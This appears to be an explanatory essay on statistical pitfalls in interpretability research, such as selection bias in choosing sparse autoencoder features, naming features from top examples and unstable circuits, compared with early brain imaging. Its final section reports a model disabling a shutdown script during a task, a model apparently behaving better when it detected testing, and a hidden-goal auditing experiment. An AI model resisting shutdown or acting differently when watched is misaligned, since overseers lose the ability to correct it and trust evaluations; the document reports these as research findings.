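Some researchers now run these checks on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that a common kind of further training leaves a detectable trace in a language model's activations. The researchers first found the trace with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 32,768 features. They then repeated the analysis with random directions, matching the number of features and how many were active at once, and still clearly detected the trace. They concluded that the trace was real but not evidence about the autoencoder's features, and chose not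 to call it an "SAE signature".

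## Which other interpretability habits resemble early brain imaging, and where does the likeness end?

Testing a method on copies of a network with random weights protects researchers against the interpretability version of the dead salmon, which is finding meaningful structure in a network that has learned nothing. It offers less protection against the other errors of early brain imaging, because researchers can also misread a network that has learned a great deal. They may measure an effect in the same data that revealed it, name a component after looking at too few examples, publish mainly the cases that worked, or rely on one analysis when another would have given a different answer.

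### The best of 16,384 features

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers thousands of features. To find one for sarcasm, they might collect sarcastic and sincere prompts, record how strongly each feature responds, and keep the feature that best separates the two kinds. A common measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random sarcastic prompt activates the feature more strongly than a random sincere one. A useless feature should score about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

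Suppose that none of the features has anything to do with sarcasm. Their scores will still scatter around 0.5. With n prompts of each kind, the standard deviation of that scatter is:

SD = √((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With 50 prompts of each kind, this comes to 0.058. Among 16,384 independent features, the luckiest will on average land about 4 standard deviations above the middle, which gives it an AUC of about 0.73. The same thing happens when researchers pick the best neuron or the best layer, though fewer candidates leave less room for luck. The table gives the average best score that chance alone would produce:

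| Prompts of each kind | Best of 12 layers | Best of 768 neurons | Best of 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

If a researcher had tested only one feature, an AUC of 0.73 from 100 prompts would have a p-value below 0.0001. Reporting that score for the best of 16,384 features would repeat the circular analysis that inflated the correlations between brain activity and personality. If the feature had scored well only by chance, it would score about 0.5 on new prompts. Real features overlap with one another and are inactive on most prompts, so the highest score produced by chance would usually be lower than 0.73, but nobody can tell how much lower without prompts that weren't used to choose the feature.

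Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control the false discovery rate in such a search. The task was to find features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using a small Pythia model and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features, a choice that did not involve the sentiment labels and so was not circular, and then used a method called knockoffs:

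1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the labels.
2. Fit one regression that predicts the labels from the real features and the copies together.
3. Calculate W for each feature, which is the size of its weight in the regression minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Find the lowest threshold, t, at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is no more than the acceptable false discovery rate.

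A useless feature is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so the number of features that score far below their copies gives an estimate of how many useless ones score far above theirs by chance. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 of the 512 features passed.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features followed a bell curve, whereas an autoencoder's features are often exactly zero. The paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise doesn't follow from the result, because a feature that duplicates a stronger one could also fail. The paper also reports 77.4% accuracy for a classifier built on the features, but this score is circular because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to choose the features and fit the classifier.

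In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on another 1,755, to avoid selecting and testing on the same data. They tested the assumption that a feature which rises and falls with a behaviour also helps cause it. Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

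Guo and colleagues disclose that they picked this example afterwards, with a rule that looked for a contrast, but their overall results agree with it. When switching off a feature had any effect, they could predict its direction 91–97% of the time from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Predictions from a linear probe were right only 17–35% of the time, worse than a coin toss. This may be because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that was active earlier in the sentence. Testing on held-out prompts corrects an inflated score, but researchers still have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the network uses it.

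### Naming a feature from its top examples

To name a feature, researchers usually read the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. This resembles reverse inference in fMRI, such as the claim that an active amygdala meant anxiety. Researchers can miss a feature's other triggers if the text they search doesn't contain them.

In the classic demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, and those from a set of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each set alone suggested a clear meaning for the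 neuron. Across four collections of text, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also ran a control in which two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of the sets drawn at random. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will resemble one another. A recognisable pattern is therefore poor evidence that a particular neuron stands for a concept.

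Autoencoders were meant to find better units than neurons, but naming those units is still a problem. Several teams had reported features for "reasoning" by comparing text that works through a problem step by step with ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, repeated this search in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, keeping the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text.

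In the main experiments, the top 100 features differed between the two kinds of text by an average of 0.68–1.04 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts of each kind and 16,384 useless features, chance would produce a difference of only about 0.13, so the features really did respond more to reasoning text. But reasoning text is full of words like "wait" and phrases like "let's break down", and a feature that detects only the phrase would separate the texts just as well.

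Ma and colleagues therefore inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this activated 45–90% of the features. These figures favour the critics' case because they count small effects and use whichever insertion method worked best, which again selects the best result out of many. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the features showed a large effect.

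Ma and colleagues then took 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words and had another language model look for counterexamples. It had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated the feature and to paraphrase reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is very demanding, and a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how features with well-established meanings would do. They also accept that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

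Errors in automatic labels spread when other researchers treat the labels as correct. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a model that learned to explain features and a second model that graded its explanations against existing labels. Of the apparent failures examined, the paper attributes 43.5% to poor labels and 27% to the explanations themselves. Missing data is one cause of poor labels. In *FADE* (2025), the text used for labelling left out concepts such as the start of a new line, so no description could mention them.

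Other labels are accurate but misleading. A participant in *DECODE* (2026) compared two features and found that one responded only to "state", while the other responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". Each description was accurate, but together the features divided the words in a way that matches no sensible concept.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a stricter procedure. Two language models wrote descriptions of features from one set of articles and tested each other's descriptions on a separate set. The test included cases where the feature was inactive but a similar one was active, so a vague description would fail. The paper also described 100 randomly chosen features alongside the 100 most important ones. This procedure tests whether a description predicts when a feature is active, but not whether the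 model being studied uses the feature for the purpose its name suggests.

### Showing the cases that worked

Case studies in interpretability have a file-drawer problem of their own, although some of the best-known researchers have been open about it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a partial substitute for the model out of 30 million features, then graphed which features influenced which others for each prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model seemed to choose the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it.

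Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or their features missed the plan.

One well-tested case is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. The researchers took some precautions that many fMRI studies lacked, such as fixing the names and groupings of features before measuring the effects of changing those features. Some of their checks could not have failed, because their method of intervening guaranteed that certain effects would match the graph. They acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, which the method did not guarantee.

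To get a success rate, researchers need to run the method on every prompt in a set. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the slow work of grouping features, previously done by hand, and found a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. This is much more informative than one graph about Dallas, but it covers only one kind of question, and the researchers already knew the intermediate answers. Finding the group does not prove that the model relied on it. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs for Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. This is a sensible way to generate ideas, but it again selects for striking cases.

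Choosing settings on a few trial cases can also make a method look better than it is. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) discloses that its researchers tuned their thresholds on pilot circuits and did not measure how much the results depended on those thresholds. They did compare their feature groups with matched random groups, a baseline that a case study alone lacks.

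### Circuits that change with the settings

Seventy teams had to analyse the same scans before fMRI researchers knew how much their conclusions depended on the pipeline. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran a similar check on circuit discovery by themselves. The methods they tested score every connection in a network by how much it affects the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. To compare two circuits, they used this measure:

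overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

They first varied only the data, drawing 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. Across three models and three simple language tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one task, a Llama model with about a billion weights had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. The most typical circuit had 28 connections and another had 10, but they shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of the prompts, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. On a task about who gave what to whom,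 two circuits shared a single connection (an overlap of 0.071). This is less troubling because both disagreed with the full model on about 69% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

The study covered one family of methods. Its measure also counts every connection equally, so circuits that differ in their peripheral connections could still share a stable core. As a tentative minimum, Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat their analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and call a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8.

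Part of the instability came from the scoring method, and later work reduced it. The standard method scores a connection by changing the input gradually from one version to another and measuring, at each step, how sensitive the output is to that connection. It gives every step equal weight, even if the connection's activation hardly changed. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) weighted each step by how much the activation changed. When they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same pool, the new method's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as the standard method's, and often more.

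They also found that some very bad scores for circuits come from the way researchers define the score:

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

Suppose the circuit's effect is wrong by 0.1. If the full model's effect is 0.5, the score is 0.2, which is fairly good. If the full model's effect is only 0.02, the same error gives a score of 5. A circuit can therefore score very badly on a sentence where the full model's effect is small.

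Better scoring did not remove the differences caused by wording. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different phrasings, and doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues had found a much higher average overlap, about 0.80, when they paraphrased prompts. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which can hide such differences.

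Autoencoders are unstable in a similar way. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. It also cites work that found the features as a whole still span similar spaces. The fMRI teams' maps likewise agreed much better before the teams applied a threshold.

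### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Despite these similarities, an artificial network is far easier to study than a brain. Researchers can read its activations directly and, apart from small rounding differences, get the same numbers every time for the same prompt. The noise in the example of 16,384 features came entirely from the choice of prompts. Scanning another 950 people would take years, but collecting another 950 prompts may take minutes. Researchers who report a score from the data they searched therefore have much less excuse than the fMRI researchers of 2005.

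Researchers can also intervene at will, without waiting for a patient who already has electrodes in the right place, but the results can mislead them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a case in which switching off a component appears to do nothing because a dormant backup takes over. It also shows that changing the activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

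Null cases are also easy to create, whereas fMRI researchers had to use resting volunteers, who keep thinking during the scan. In the Dead Salmons paper, Méloux and colleagues list several nulls that need no retraining, including randomizing the weights of one block of layers and randomly rotating the activations in the layer under study. Researchers can also resample activations they have already saved. They still have to pick the right null, because different nulls suit different questions.

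Brain imaging has some advantages over interpretability. People share a rough anatomy, so a finding about the visual cortex in one group usually applies to another. Two networks trained from different random starting points have no such shared layout, and neuron 221 in one has no particular counterpart in the other. Studying one language model is more like scanning a single volunteer for many hours than scanning a group.

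Anyone can rerun a circuit analysis on GPT-2, but Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on its planning in poems. Those outsiders are in much the same position as readers of an fMRI paper whose scans were never shared.

### Is usefulness test enough?

Another advantage is that researchers can often check whether an interpretation helps them do something. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this its main standard and announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team argues that researchers fool themselves easily, so they should tie each project to a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal, and try the simplest methods first.

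The team bases this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with few active features. In hindsight, it could not say how much a somewhat lower error mattered. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

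Simple methods are sometimes enough to explain a model's behavior. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

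A proxy task can also test understanding. In an experiment the team cites, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Like the blind test Farah proposed for the swing-voter study, this prevents researchers from fitting a story to an answer they already have.

The team recognises that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss real deception. The team also accepts that open-ended, curiosity-driven research may lead to larger discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to support.

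The Dead Salmons paper argues that a score for usefulness also needs a baseline and an error estimate, and the DeepMind team's own leading example shows why. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this detection, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The experiment was a practical use of interpretability because it exposed a weakness in the tests.

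To interpret the 8%, researchers also need to know how the model behaves when they subtract an unrelated direction of the same size, because any large disturbance might make it behave worse. In a replication by the UK AI Security Institute, unrelated directions changed the results about as much as the intended ones, according to gentic.news.

The number of trials also matters. If a rate of 8% meant 4 bad responses in 50 trials, compared with none in 50 before, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 19%, and the difference would not be significant on a standard test (p = 0.12). With 40 in 500 against none in 500, the rate would clearly have risen. If the researchers had tried many layers and strengths and reported the combination with the largest effect, they would need fresh trials to measure that effect, just as they would for the best of 16,384 features.
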